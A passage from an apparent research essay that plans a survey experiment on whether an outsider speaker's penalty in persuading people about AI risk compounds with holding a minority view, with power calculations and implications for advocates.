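| Difference of 0.1 between compounding in public and in private | 6,280 | about 50,000 |

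Brodeur and colleagues planned their experiment to detect a gap of 0.2 and had about 430 people in each group. Detecting compounding takes four times as many people even if it is as large as a gap between two speakers, and sixteen times as many if it is half as large.

A survey company could recruit 12,500 members of the public, but it would have to start with about 18,000 if only 70% returned after two weeks. If people were also asked for their opinions before the warning, and their answers before and after had a correlation of 0.7, about 6,400 people would be enough at the first measurement, although some might then stick to their original answer to seem consistent.

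The same design is unrealistic for ML researchers. At a response rate of 10%, getting 12,500 answers would require 125,000 invitations, more than six times as many as AI Impacts sent for its latest survey. Its earlier survey of 2,778 researchers was the biggest of its kind at the time, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A sample of that size could reliably detect compounding only if it were about 0.21 or more, and the minimum rises to 0.28 with the 1,580 researchers in the latest survey.

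One solution is to give every researcher four short warnings on different subjects, one for each cell, and randomise which subject goes with which speaker. Differences between generally agreeable and generally sceptical people then largely cancel out. If each person's answers to the four warnings had a correlation of 0.5, a total of about 1,570 researchers would be enough to detect compounding of 0.1. But researchers who saw four biographies might guess the purpose and try to look fair. A separate analysis of answers to the first warning could check for this, though it would detect only large effects.

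The sender of the invitation could also affect who takes part. Researchers who most distrust organisations that campaign on AI risk might not open an invitation from one. A university could instead invite people to a general study of how researchers evaluate arguments, and explain the full purpose afterwards.

### What advocates could learn from the results

Each explanation for the double-minority handicap predicts a different pattern.

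| Result | Explanation it supports | What an advocate could infer |
|---|---|---|
| The outsider does worse only when she has something to gain | Suspected self-interest | Choose a speaker with no stake, or mention what speaking costs her |
| The outsider does worse whatever her stake, especially among people attached to their own group | Social identification | Choose an insider, or emphasise a group that speaker and audience share |
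| The outsider does worse only in public answers | Reluctance to side openly with outsiders | Use private meetings and anonymous votes |
| The outsider does better on related questions, or after two weeks | Closer attention to an outsider's argument | Do not replace her because of a cold first reaction |

Whether the penalties compound affects which speaker should make which argument. Suppose a campaign has one insider and one outsider, and must present a majority view and a minority view to equally large audiences. With the invented figures used earlier, the total shift is 1.3 whether the insider presents the majority view (1.0 + 0.3) or the minority view (0.7 + 0.6). If compounding reduces the outsider's shift on the minority view to 0.1, the total is still 1.3 when the insider presents that view, but only 1.1 when the outsider does. In that case, campaigns should have insiders present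 their least popular claims.

To show whether outsiders should soften their style, the experiment would also need blunt and mild versions of each warning. If bluntness hurt outsiders more than insiders, an effective altruist could reasonably choose gentler wording. But an advocate who thinks extinction is likely would mislead her audience if she weakened the claim itself and said only that AI deserves some concern. She could start with that point and then explain why she goes further.

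A lower score for the openly effective altruist speaker would not show that advocates should hide their affiliation, because an opponent may reveal it later. To compare the effects, the scientist could disclose her affiliation to some participants at the start, and a critic could reveal it to others afterwards. Suppose that disclosing it herself lowers her score by 0.1 standard deviations and that the critic's revelation lowers it by 0.3. Hiding the affiliation would then preserve more influence only if the chance of discovery were below one in three, and for a well-known advocate it is probably much higher. Her listeners may also have a right to know who funds her.

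A penalty of 0.1 is small for a single talk. If 50 out of 100 listeners would accept a claim from an insider, about 46 would accept it from an outsider. The outsider could make up the difference with a 9% larger audience, so an outside advocate with a large following would often persuade more people by speaking herself than by finding a less well-known insider.
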